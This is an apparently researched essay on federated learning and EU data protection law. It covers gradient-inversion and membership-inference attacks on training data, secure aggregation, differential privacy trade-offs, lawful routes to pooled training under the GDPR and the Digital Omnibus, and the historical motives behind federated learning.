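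2. It works out which words the other clients' texts contained.
3. It builds candidate sentences from those words and checks whether each sentence's gradient is present in the average.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has confirmed, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the process.

In one test, four clients each trained on 32 short movie reviews. The new attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and repeated subtraction raised this to 100, or 78%, with no false recoveries. The best result in more heavily mixed averages was 80%. Three earlier methods, including DAGER and SOMP, recovered no complete sentence in any setting tested. Changing the number of local training steps did not affect the new attack, which undermines any general claim that federated averaging hides the data.

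The second step alone would be a leak. In the same test, the attacker identified 866 of the 921 words and word fragments in the clients' texts, with no false positives. A consortium training on doctors' notes might not want a partner to learn that the notes contained a patient's surname or the name of a rare disease.

The attack works fully on only one design of language model, and the three models tested were fairly old and small, with 160 million to 6 billion weights. Recovery fell to about 40% when the average contained 512 sentences, and approached zero when it contained far more. With emails, the attack recovered everything up to 48 tokens (words or fragments of words) but did much worse at 96, where a third of the sentences it reported were wrong. A hospital that trains on thousands of long notes per round is well outside this range, but several small clinics fine-tuning a model on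 short messages could be within it.

### Membership inference on finished models

An attacker who can't rebuild a record may still be able to find out whether it was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on.

Shokri and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a record was in a model's training data. They trained imitation models on similar data, so they knew which records each imitation had used. They then trained another model to distinguish those records from others by the confidence of the imitations' predictions, and applied it to the real target. Against models trained on Texas hospital stays, the attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker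 needed only the target's answers to queries. The target was trained on pooled data, so this risk isn't specific to federated learning, but federated learning doesn't remove it.

The EDPB's draft test requires more than an average accuracy such as 70%. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge an attack by how many training records it identifies while mislabelling almost no other records as training data. By this measure, their attack identified about ten times as many records as earlier attacks did.

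Participants in federated learning have more information than Shokri's attacker did, because they hold the model itself and see how it changes from round to round. Malpetti and colleagues are less worried about genetic data. They cite a study that used just 25 genes to identify a person from the results of a genetic association study, but they think such studies assume unrealistic access to data and models.

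### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is meant to prevent attacks on a single client's update. In the worked example of federated averaging, clients A, B and C made weighted contributions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 to one of the model's weights. With secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. A and B might choose 5, A and C 7, and B and C 4.

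| Client | Contribution | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | + 5 + 7 | 12.2 |
| B | 0.3 | − 5 + 4 | −0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | − 7 − 4 | −10.7 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The server can add up the values it receives to get the correct total of 0.8, but it can't learn anything useful about A's contribution from 12.2. Real systems use very large masks and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so every possible value looks equally likely.

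If C's connection fails after the masks are agreed, A's and B's masks no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) solved this by having clients give one another pieces of their secrets in advance. If enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. With 1,024 clients each sending about a million numbers, the protocol increased the data sent by 73%. Three hospitals would hardly notice this, since most updates are only a few megabytes, according to Malpetti and colleagues.

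Malpetti and colleagues also describe a simpler design with two servers. Each client adds random noise to its contribution, sends the noisy version to one server and the noise to the other, and the servers remove only the total noise. This takes little computing power, but the clients have to trust the two servers not to share what they receive with each other.

Secure aggregation masks each participant's update but leaves the sum of the updates and every version of the shared model exposed. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues uses only these, so the masks wouldn't stop it.

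A dishonest server may also be able to get around them. It could send Lyon the real model and send Munich and Boston rigged ones that produce updates of zero, so the total would equal Lyon's update. The hospitals can prevent this trick by checking that they all received the same model.

### What differential privacy costs

The limit that differential privacy sets has a precise form. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

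P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular woman's record was in the training data. If δ is small enough to ignore, seeing a model trained with ε = 0.5 can raise that to at most 62%. With ε = 8 the maximum is 99.97%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well.

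Developers achieve differential privacy in two steps. They first clip each record's gradient, shrinking it if it is longer than a chosen limit. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of 5, so a limit of 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). They then add random noise in proportion to the limit, enough to hide any one record's contribution. For phones, they normally clip each phone's whole update instead, so that the privacy guarantee covers everything a user typed.

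Clipping without noise isn't enough to prevent the recovery of training text. In the movie review test, Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered 100 of 128 sentences after clipping, but they recovered none at any noise level they tried.

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi and colleagues (2016) measured how much the noise reduces accuracy on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained on pooled data, with δ set at 1 in 100,000. The last column gives the maximum certainty an attacker who starts at 50% can reach, ignoring δ.

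| ε | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs | Attacker's maximum certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.3% | about 80% | No limit |
| 8 | 97% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 4 | Not reported | 70% | 98% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 90% | Not reported | 62% |

Methods have since improved. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification Through Scale* (De et al., 2022) reached 81.4% on the same photographs at ε = 8, though good networks trained without privacy protection score above 95%. The loss of accuracy also depends on the amount of data. The noise needed to hide one patient is the same whether a batch contains 100 patients or 10,000, so it distorts the larger batch's average far less. Small hospitals and studies of rare diseases, for which collaboration is most useful, therefore lose the most accuracy.

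Zhu and colleagues tested whether adding noise could stop their attack on images without much loss of accuracy. The attack still worked at a noise level that reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3%. Ten times as much noise stopped it, but accuracy fell to 45.3%. Neither they nor Shrikanth and colleagues state the ε that their noise corresponds to, so a hospital can't use either result to choose a noise level for its own system.

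### What a lawyer can conclude from an attack

A successful experiment proves that recovery is possible under the conditions tested, which refutes the claim that updates can never contain personal data. It doesn't show that recovery is reasonably likely in Lyon. That depends on the consortium's model, batch sizes and number of training steps, on who can see the updates, and on whether anyone could link a recovered row to a patient. *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents a stronger attack, says that researchers have a poor understanding of when such attacks are a realistic threat.

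A better attack may later recover data that current attacks cannot. Valadi and colleagues think a large improvement is unlikely for images, since the basic method has hardly changed in seven years. But for text, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered sentences in settings where earlier attacks had recovered none. The most useful evidence for a regulator would be a test on the consortium's actual system, using the best attacks available for its type of data and repeated when better ones appear.

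Regulators sometimes have to decide without such a test. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information, and that one participant could potentially, though not easily, reconstruct another's data. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result. If that is right, data protection law discouraged federated learning in this case because of what an attacker might be able to do.

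## Lawful ways to train on pooled data

A privacy law pushes organisations towards federated learning only as far as it closes off easier ways to get the same model. Pooling the records is usually easier, and the GDPR leaves several lawful ways to do it. Suppose the three hospitals gave up on federated learning and put all 100,000 records in one database in Munich. The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU, not bringing them in, so even Boston could take part if American law allowed it. For Lyon and Munich, the main routes compare with federated training roughly like this:

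| Route to a pooled database | Burden | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | About the same | Somewhat higher, because more patients may refuse |
| Legitimate interest | Less engineering, more to justify | Higher, especially if people wouldn't expect the use |
| Research provisions | Less engineering, similar paperwork | Higher if someone breaches the database |
| Coded records under contract | Less engineering | Higher, because the recipient may be able to identify people |
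| Transfer agreements, if the database is abroad | More paperwork | Much higher |
| Secure processing environment | Less engineering, more waiting | Similar |

The hospitals would normally combine several of these. For example, a research project still needs a legal basis and will usually work on coded records.

### Consent and research

A hospital that relies on consent has little reason to prefer either pooling or federated learning, because it would have to ask patients before training on their records in both cases. More patients might agree if their records stayed in the hospital. But patients too ill to answer would be missing from the training data either way, which is a serious problem for a sepsis model.

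The research provisions are probably the hospitals' best route. Medical researchers were pooling coded patient records from several hospitals long before federated learning existed. Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for this and gives pseudonymisation as an example. It also requires researchers to use data that don't identify anyone if they can achieve their purpose that way. A regulator could read this as favouring federated learning, but that reading is awkward because each hospital would still train on identifiable records.

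A company can use the research provisions too. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a 21 May draft that would amend the GDPR, states that research may also further commercial interests if it is autonomous and contributes to general knowledge. Whether a project qualifies would depend on its objective characteristics, not only on what the controller calls it.

### The three steps of legitimate interest

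Private companies that train AI on personal data often rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB applied this legal basis to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, and to data copied from websites in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July. A company has to pass all three steps of the test:

1. It is pursuing a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud.
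2. It needs to process the personal data to achieve this.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

Federated learning could in theory become compulsory at step 2, because pooling isn't necessary if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Suppose three banks want to pool payment records to detect fraud. If a pooled model catches 950 frauds in every 1,000 and a federated one catches 948, the banks would struggle to explain why they need the pool. If the federated model catches only 850, they have a good case for pooling. Neither the EDPB nor the EU's Court of Justice has said how large the gap must be, and the banks could also argue about cost.

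At step 3, the banks would weigh what customers expect and what harm the training could do. Keeping the records apart would help them, but so would cheaper measures such as coding the records, deleting them early or letting customers opt out. Banks that fail the test could be fined, and the EDPB's opinion also allows for a regulator to order the deletion of the training data or even the model. Federated training without a legal basis carries the same risk.

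Developers of large language models generally train on pooled data, much of it copied from the web. Federated learning is hardly an alternative for them, because millions of websites would have to act as clients. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that the EDPB thinks consent is probably unavailable too, since a developer usually has no direct relationship with the people whose data it collects. That leaves legitimate interest, for which the developer has to document its reasons case by case.

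In the summary of its draft, the EDPB suggests reducing the risks with filters that exclude certain categories of data, synthetic data, prompt deletion, pseudonymisation, and measures to stop a model from memorising and repeating its training data. The summary doesn't mention federated learning. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, controllers who use measures like these are much more likely to pass the balancing test. The guidelines don't cover an organisation's own data, so they offer the banks and hospitals little direct guidance. But they show that the EDPB is willing to accept pooling on an enormous scale, with safeguards.

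### Coded records and transfers

The SRB ruling made it more attractive for the hospitals to send coded records to an independent institute under contract. Even if the records still count as personal data in the institute's hands, the hospitals can pool them if they have a legal basis and an exception for health data applies. They would save the cost of running three local training systems. But they would have to trust the institute with 60 medical values for each patient, whereas the Berlin server would receive only model updates.

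Transfer agreements are the least attractive route. A pooled database in Boston would need one of the GDPR's transfer mechanisms, and penalties for unlawful transfers can be severe. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* lists a €530 million fine on TikTok after an inquiry into transfers of European users' data to China. A consortium can often avoid the problem without federated learning by putting the database in Europe, as in the Munich example, but only if the non-European partner is willing and able to send its records there.

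### Secure processing environments

The EU's European Health Data Space (EHDS), created by Regulation 2025/327, will give health researchers another way to pool data. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders will have to make many kinds of health records available for approved purposes, including research and training algorithms. A developer applies to a national health data access body for a permit, then works on the records inside a supervised facility called a secure processing environment. The developer may take out only non-personal results. Patients can opt out, but the developer doesn't need each patient's consent.

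For the sepsis model, this would have several advantages over federated learning. An analyst could compare the French and German records to check for bias. The developer would have to show that the model was anonymous only once, when it left the environment, whereas in federated learning an update leaves each hospital every round. A hospital also could not simply refuse to take part, as it could in a voluntary consortium.

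Article 61(3) of the EHDS regulation also forbids users to reidentify patients. The Commission's recitals in the Council's May draft cite this as an example of a legal prohibition that can make identification unlikely. The EDPB gives a contractual ban less weight, so the environment has a legal advantage that the hospitals can't create by signing an agreement among themselves.

The main drawbacks are delay and dependence on public bodies. An access body can take months to decide on an application and may charge fees. Boston's records would be outside the scheme. If the French and German bodies each kept their records in their own environment, the developer might use federated learning between the two. So the EHDS could reduce demand for federated learning within a country while creating some across borders.

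### What courts and regulators have accepted

In the best-known European ruling on pooled AI training, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025 to block Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia had asked for an injunction. In the court's preliminary view, Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative, and users' interests didn't outweigh Meta's. The court took into account that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private.

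This ruling was made in urgent proceedings after a summary review, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also concerned data that Meta already held on its own servers, so there was no transfer for federated learning to prevent. The ruling is weak evidence about whether hospitals or banks may combine separate databases, but it makes it harder to argue that the GDPR generally forbids training on pooled data.

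Meta's dealings with the Irish regulator, which supervises it for the whole EU, fit the same pattern. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on pooled posts at the regulator's request. It went ahead in May 2025 after agreeing to clearer notices, a simpler objection form and further safeguards, none of which required it to stop pooling the posts. The regulator has been less accommodating with X, and in 2025 opened an inquiry into the company's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI.

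Much of this supervision happens before a product launches. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which the regulator tries to influence a design before any processing begins. The Commission discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Some of these talks may have encouraged companies to use PETs, but such advice seldom leads to a public decision that a researcher could count.

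No known European court ruling or regulator's decision has required an organisation to use federated learning instead of pooling data, or prohibited federated learning as such. The Swedish regulator came closest to rejecting it in its conclusion about the heart failure pilot, but that was guidance to the participants, not an order. A lawyer who told a client in 2019 that only federated training would be lawful was therefore giving very cautious advice, which no authority has since confirmed.

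### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. The part that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part that amends the GDPR is still being negotiated. Two of the Commission's proposals matter most for training.

One proposal would have changed the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if someone else had such means. If the organisation passed the information to someone who could identify the person, it would become personal data only for that recipient. Under this rule, the Berlin company could more easily have treated Lyon's updates as outside the GDPR. But a research institute could have treated a pooled database of coded records the same way. Because coded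 records carry more legal risk than updates today, pooling would probably have gained more than federated learning.

The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, called the new definition of personal data the right approach in principle. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed it in a joint opinion in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Member states dropped the redefinition from their drafts the same month.

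The other proposal, a new Article 88c, would have stated in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the two data protection bodies favoured it with safeguards, but that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected it in a draft of 15 April. In September, a leaked draft from the Irish Presidency brought it back as Article 88bis.

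The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and then adopted a common position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives the fullest account of what it would change:

- **Legal basis:** a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and the balancing test still applies.
- **Safeguards:** every use of personal data for AI needs protective measures and is subject to the right to object under Article 21, whatever its legal basis.
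- **Sensitive data:** health data and other special categories may be present in training data only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.
- **Coded data:** under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that can't identify the people in them. They become personal again if it passes them to someone who can. Anyone who processes them on another's behalf stays under the GDPR.

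Reports of the deal differ on whether the definition of personal data has changed. White writes that the Council kept it, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a "relative definition". Both are defensible, because the definition's wording stays the same but Article 25a would write much of the SRB ruling into the law.

### noyb's objection and the case for the change

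The privacy group noyb (2026), led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the agreed text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the text would automatically make it lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI", even data that people entered decades ago, and that the largest American companies would gain most because they hold the most data. It also points out that the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already exist, so repeating them adds no protection.

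The claim that AI training would automatically be lawful seems too strong, since Article 88bis relies on a legal basis that includes a balancing test. ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, argues more carefully in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the article could create a presumption that AI development is valuable and so tilt the balance against individuals. ETUCE was responding to the September draft, before the Council added the reference to the right to object, but that addition doesn't resolve its concern. noyb is also right that most of the safeguards already existed.

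ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once training has begun, for the same reason that erasure is difficult. It concludes that the Commission's version of the article "clarifies, but it does not transform".

Supporters value legal clarity. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) argues that European start-ups face legal uncertainty and fragmented national enforcement, while the United States and China have made large-scale training easier. A clear rule may help a start-up that can't afford months of legal advice more than it helps Meta, which has already won in Cologne. noyb replies that most European companies lack the data and capital to compete, whatever the law allows.

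Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. The GDPR already allows this in some cases, so their answers may partly reflect unease about current practice.

Member states were divided too. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to having rules for a particular technology in the GDPR. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text. Germany's vote is poor evidence that it found the AI rule too permissive, because Germany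 had been pushing to exempt whole groups of organisations from the GDPR.

The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until then. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has said she won't compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, so the final law could look quite different.

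### Whether the change would weaken the incentive

Article 88bis would change little for hospitals. Public hospitals mostly rely on their public task as the legal basis for processing data, and the exception for sensitive data covers only data that a developer didn't set out to use. A sepsis model needs health data, so its developers would still need consent, the research provisions or another existing exception. Article 25a matters more to hospitals. If it makes them more confident about sending coded records to an independent institute, some will choose that over federated learning. It would do less for a hospital that hires the institute as its processor, because the institute would stay under the GDPR.

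Companies with large stores of ordinary personal data would gain more from Article 88bis. If the three banks were unsure whether they could pool their payment records, a clear reference to legitimate interest would make pooling easier to defend. They would still have to show that pooling was necessary and address concerns about confidentiality and competition.

A separate EU rule, which the Council kept, also covers data on phones. A company generally needs consent to read information from someone's device, unless this is necessary for a service the person asked for or another exemption applies. A keyboard company therefore couldn't rely on Article 88bis alone to upload to its servers what people type. Federated training may need the same consent, since the training program also reads information on the phone.

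The safeguards could encourage the use of PETs, but only weakly. In the recitals to its original proposal, the Commission listed "state of the art privacy preserving techniques for AI training" among the factors that favour a company in the balancing test. Federated learning would presumably count, but so would many cheaper techniques, and a recital creates no duty to use any of them. The Council's wording in the May draft calls for data minimisation when choosing sources and training the model, and for protection against disclosing data that remain in the model. Federated learning helps with minimisation between organisations, but a company worried about disclosure would do better to add differential privacy.

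The Council's text would probably weaken the legal incentive for federated learning slightly, because it makes pooling safer to defend without making federated training much easier. A rule closer to what Spain wanted, requiring companies to show why a less intrusive method wouldn't work, would strengthen that incentive. The GDPR's necessity test arguably requires this already, but no regulator has yet used it to insist on federated learning.

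## What the inventors and early adopters said they were responding to

No regulator has required federated learning, so privacy law could only have spread the method by giving people a reason to choose it. Their reasons first appear in the papers and announcements that introduced federated learning, and in older projects that analysed medical records in a similar way.

### Google's reasons before the GDPR

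Google researchers described federated learning shortly before they named it. Konečný, McMahan and Ramage (2015), in *Federated Optimization*, wanted to learn from what people do on their phones, such as which word they type next or which photos they share. They thought leaving the data there could reduce network traffic and add privacy protection, and they cited no law.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the name "federated learning" in *Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging*, the first version of the founding paper. They posted it on 17 February 2016, ten weeks before the EU adopted the GDPR. Their reasons were that phone data are often "privacy sensitive, large in quantity, or both", that storing them centrally brings "risks and responsibilities", and that phones offer cheap computing power. They cited one policy document, a White House report on consumer privacy,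 and didn't mention European law.

Saving network traffic is a weaker reason for federated learning than it seems. A phone that uploads its data sends them once, but in federated learning it sends an update in every round it joins. McMahan and colleagues therefore claimed a saving only where the data are large compared with the model, as with high-resolution photos. Text can be much smaller than the model. In one of their experiments, the clients were 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays, with about 3.6 megabytes of training text between them. The model had 866,578 weights, or about 3.5 megabytes at the usual four bytes each, so a single update from one role was almost as large as the training text of all the roles combined.

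Google first tested federated learning on its phone keyboard, which produces little data, so privacy is a more plausible reason for that choice than reducing network traffic. The 10- to 100-fold reduction in traffic that Google later advertised was relative to a simpler kind of federated training, not to uploading the data.

When the inventors cited privacy, they may still have had privacy law, or the prospect of it, in mind. The White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012) proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. One of them, "focused collection", would give people a right to reasonable limits on the personal data that companies collect and keep. McMahan and colleagues called federated learning a direct application of this principle.

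The proposal was nonbinding, as Levi noted in *Privacy Update*, a law firm's note on the report. The Obama administration asked Congress to enact it and, in the meantime, encouraged companies to sign up to codes of conduct that the FTC could enforce. Four years later, in the same month that McMahan and colleagues posted their paper, The New York Times reported in *Obama's effort on consumer privacy falls short, critics say* that little had come of it. Google may have wanted to be ready for a future American law, but by then the threat of one was fairly weak.

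Engineers invented federated learning before the GDPR took effect, but European law may still have influenced them. The EU had had a data protection directive since 1995. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and negotiators agreed on the text in December 2015, so Google's lawyers would have known it was coming.

McMahan and colleagues used "data minimisation" as another name for the White House's principle, though modern readers may take the phrase as a reference to Article 5 of the GDPR. The White House based its list on principles that an American government department set out in 1973, which also underlie several international privacy frameworks. In 2019 Avent and colleagues still described federated learning in terms of "focused" collection and data minimisation. This language shows that privacy principles mattered to them, but not which law, if any, they had in mind.

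McMahan and colleagues thought federated learning was strictly better for privacy than uploading the raw data, but they didn't present the updates as anonymous. They warned in a footnote that, for one simple type of language model, an update could reveal exactly which words a person had typed.

### What Google said once the GDPR was law

Google publicly announced federated learning in April 2017, a year after the EU adopted the GDPR and thirteen months before it began to apply. McMahan and Ramage (2017) promised smarter models, faster responses and lower power use, "all while ensuring privacy", but mentioned no law. They also wrote that Google would keep improving its cloud-based training, since the data for many models, such as Gmail's spam filters, were already in the cloud.

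Google used federated learning to reach data it hadn't collected. A company worried mainly about legal exposure would presumably have started with the personal data it already held. Konečný (2017) gives a similar account in the doctoral thesis *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning*. The main motivation came from companies handling user-generated data, and the proposed alternative was to avoid collecting it.

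The reasons had hardly changed by March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply. *Introducing TensorFlow Federated* (Ingerman and Ostrowski, 2019), which presented Google's software for federated learning, says that centralising data can be a problem if the data are "sensitive or expensive to centralize".

This silence about the law is only weak evidence that the law didn't matter. Engineers write papers for other engineers, and a company has little reason to suggest in public that its usual way of training models is legally risky. Internal legal advice would be much better evidence, but companies rarely publish it.

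### Medical records before federated learning

Health researchers were analysing data where it was held well before 2016. In 2007 Congress passed an act that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, which it launched as Sentinel in May 2008. Insurers and other organisations keep their own records, and the FDA sends them queries. Like federated learning, Sentinel avoids a central database, though it was not built to train a shared model.

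The FDA decided early on that it preferred a distributed system, and named patient privacy as a key benefit. The FDA's *The Sentinel Initiative* refers to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, so the agency clearly had privacy law in mind. But HIPAA doesn't seem to have forced the decision. The pilot, which covered 70 million Americans, was distributed even though the organisations in it needed neither HIPAA waivers nor approval from their ethics boards. According to a summary of a March 2011 meeting published by the think tank Brookings (2012), they needed neither because the work supported the FDA's public health mission.

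This is close to a test of what people build when a privacy law doesn't stand in their way, but it isn't a clean one, because the same summary describes a policy of sharing only the minimum necessary data, which is also a HIPAA principle. Still, there were good reasons for the design that had little to do with the law. Participation was voluntary, and the FDA promised that owners would continue to manage their data. An insurer that is free to refuse is easier to recruit if it doesn't have to hand over its records. *Learning to Share Health Care Data*, a timeline of American health data networks, gives another practical reason: Sentinel's data format closely resembled that of an existing research network, which made it easier for that network's members to join.

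DataSHIELD, a free software project for medical researchers, is much closer to federated learning. *Data harmonization and federated analysis of population-based studies* explains how it fits a statistical model across several studies. A central computer sends the same commands to each study's server, and each server returns two summaries of its records. The score shows which way to move the model's coefficients, and the information shows how far. The central computer adds up each summary across the studies, adjusts the coefficients and repeats the process until the coefficients stop changing.

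Suppose a model has one coefficient, currently 0.30. Three studies return scores of 4, 2 and −1, totaling 5, and information of 20, 20 and 10, totaling 50. The coefficient moves by 5 ÷ 50 = 0.10, to 0.40. Pooling the records would give the same step, because both totals are sums over individual people. The score is a gradient, so this is nearly the simplest variant of federated learning. McMahan and colleagues made the idea work for neural networks, on huge numbers of unreliable phones.

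According to *DataSHIELD*, a later paper about the platform, the project began in 2009 to address "privacy and data sharing challenges", and its developers update it to comply with laws such as the GDPR. The tool was nine years old when the GDPR took effect, so the regulation added new requirements to an existing project.

Papers about DataSHIELD give several reasons for using it, and only some are legal:

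- *Orchestrating privacy-protected big data analyses of data from different resources*, from 2021, mentions "ethico-legal constraints" on bringing data together.
- *dsSynthetic* adds the fear of losing control of data.
- *Strengths and limitations of non-disclosive data analysis* mentions researchers' concerns about intellectual ownership.
- *‘dstidyverse’*, from 2025, refers to data protection legislation and local data management policies.

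A team that spent ten years recruiting patients for a study may not want a rival to have a copy of the data, even if the law allows it. Where the reasons for not sharing are legal, the 1995 directive, national laws and medical confidentiality could all have played a part, but the GDPR can't have been the original reason.

### How the GDPR entered the argument

Legal reasons became more prominent as researchers applied federated learning to institutions. Sheller, Reina and colleagues introduced the method to medical imaging in *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data* (2018), five months after the GDPR took effect. They wrote that centralising medical data faces "legal, privacy, technical, and data-ownership challenges", especially between countries.

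Their experiment, however, used brain scans that ten institutions had already contributed to a public dataset. The federated model scored 0.852 on a measure of overlap with experts' markings, where 1 is perfect, and a model trained on the pooled scans scored 0.862. This was good evidence that hospitals could use federated learning without losing much accuracy, but the project hadn't needed federated learning to overcome a legal barrier.

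*Distributed deep learning for robust multi-site segmentation of CT imaging* (2019), a similar American study, trained a model alternately on brain scans from the National Institutes of Health and from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. It describes transfers of "protected health information", HIPAA's term, as often impractical or prohibited.

The GDPR was far more prominent in the February 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues, who listed it as a keyword and made it the subject of their first figure. They hoped to shift attention in AI from improving models to combining data in ways that comply with privacy law. They also cited two Chinese laws from 2017, the Cyber Security Law and the General Principles of the Civil Law. By their account, these laws forbid internet businesses to leak or tamper with personal information and require contracts for data deals with third parties to include data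 protection duties.

Yang and colleagues' legal argument isn't very strong. They claim that conventional data deals violate laws such as the GDPR because users may not know how others will use the resulting models. Federated learning doesn't solve this problem, since a user whose data stay in the bank still doesn't know how others will use the model. The Chinese rules, as they describe them, regulate data deals rather than ban them.

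It is also unclear why the GDPR would have driven the work at WeBank, since the regulation wouldn't normally apply to an online bank serving customers in China. Chinese law and commercial rivalry are more likely influences. However, the GDPR was the privacy law an international audience was most likely to recognise.

Avent and colleagues, who wrote their survey after a workshop at Google in June 2019, mentioned confidentiality and "legal constraints" on sharing data. They also said that even a single company may be unable to combine data from different regions. This seems to refer to the rules on sending data abroad, but they didn't name a statute in that passage.

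By 2020 the GDPR was the starting point for whole papers. Truong and colleagues listed industry competition, complicated administrative procedures and, "essentially", data protection rules such as the GDPR as barriers to combining data. The first two items repeat Yang and colleagues' list almost word for word. Researchers often borrow from one another's introductions, so many of the papers that cite the GDPR may not reflect an independent judgement about why the method is needed.

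The stated reasons developed roughly like this:

| Date | Source | Main reasons | Law or policy cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 onwards | FDA, on Sentinel | Privacy, owners' control of data | HIPAA |
| November 2015 | Konečný and colleagues | Network traffic, privacy | None |
| February 2016 | McMahan and colleagues | Sensitive data, large data, cheap computing | White House proposal |
| April 2017 | McMahan and Ramage | Better models, speed, power use, privacy | None |
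| October 2018 | Sheller and colleagues | Legal, privacy, technical and ownership problems | Unspecified |
| February 2019 | Yang and colleagues | Isolated data, regulation, competition, bureaucracy | GDPR and two Chinese laws |
| December 2019 | Avent and colleagues | Confidentiality, legal constraints | Unspecified |
| 2020 | Truong and colleagues | Regulation, competition, bureaucracy | GDPR |

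The CCPA doesn't appear in the table because it came after Google's early papers, and the later authors didn't name it among the reasons quoted here. No one seems to have published a count of how often federated learning papers cite the GDPR or the CCPA.

### Whether the law came second

The reasons people gave for their work are fairly good evidence of when a concern arose. They also show what authors expected to persuade reviewers, funders or customers. From about 2019, helping with the GDPR was evidently an accepted reason to work on federated learning. But stated reasons can't show what people would have built without the law, and authors have an incentive to connect their work to whatever worries their readers.

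Federated learning may have come first, with the GDPR later becoming a justification for it. This explanation fits its use on phones very well. Google had the idea, a working algorithm and a test on real users before the GDPR applied, and its public reasons barely changed afterwards. Looking back, Zhao and colleagues attribute federated learning's popularity to privacy and to the power of combining many weak devices, not to any particular law.

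That reading fits institutions less well. Medical researchers had DataSHIELD and Sentinel long before 2018, but the people who pushed to bring federated learning to hospitals and banks did so around the time the GDPR took effect, and they mentioned legal barriers. As part of that push, Yang and colleagues extended the term "federated learning" to all privacy-preserving, decentralised, collaborative machine learning, which would arguably include a model fitted with DataSHIELD in 2013. Some of the growth in "federated learning" after 2018 may therefore be older work under a newer name.

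Even if federated learning came before the law, the law could still have led organizations to adopt it. Suppose a hospital's managers refused to fund its data scientists' participation in a federated study in 2017, then agreed in 2019 when the data scientists pointed to the GDPR's fines. Research papers would seldom record such a decision, because the people who write them usually don't approve the budget.

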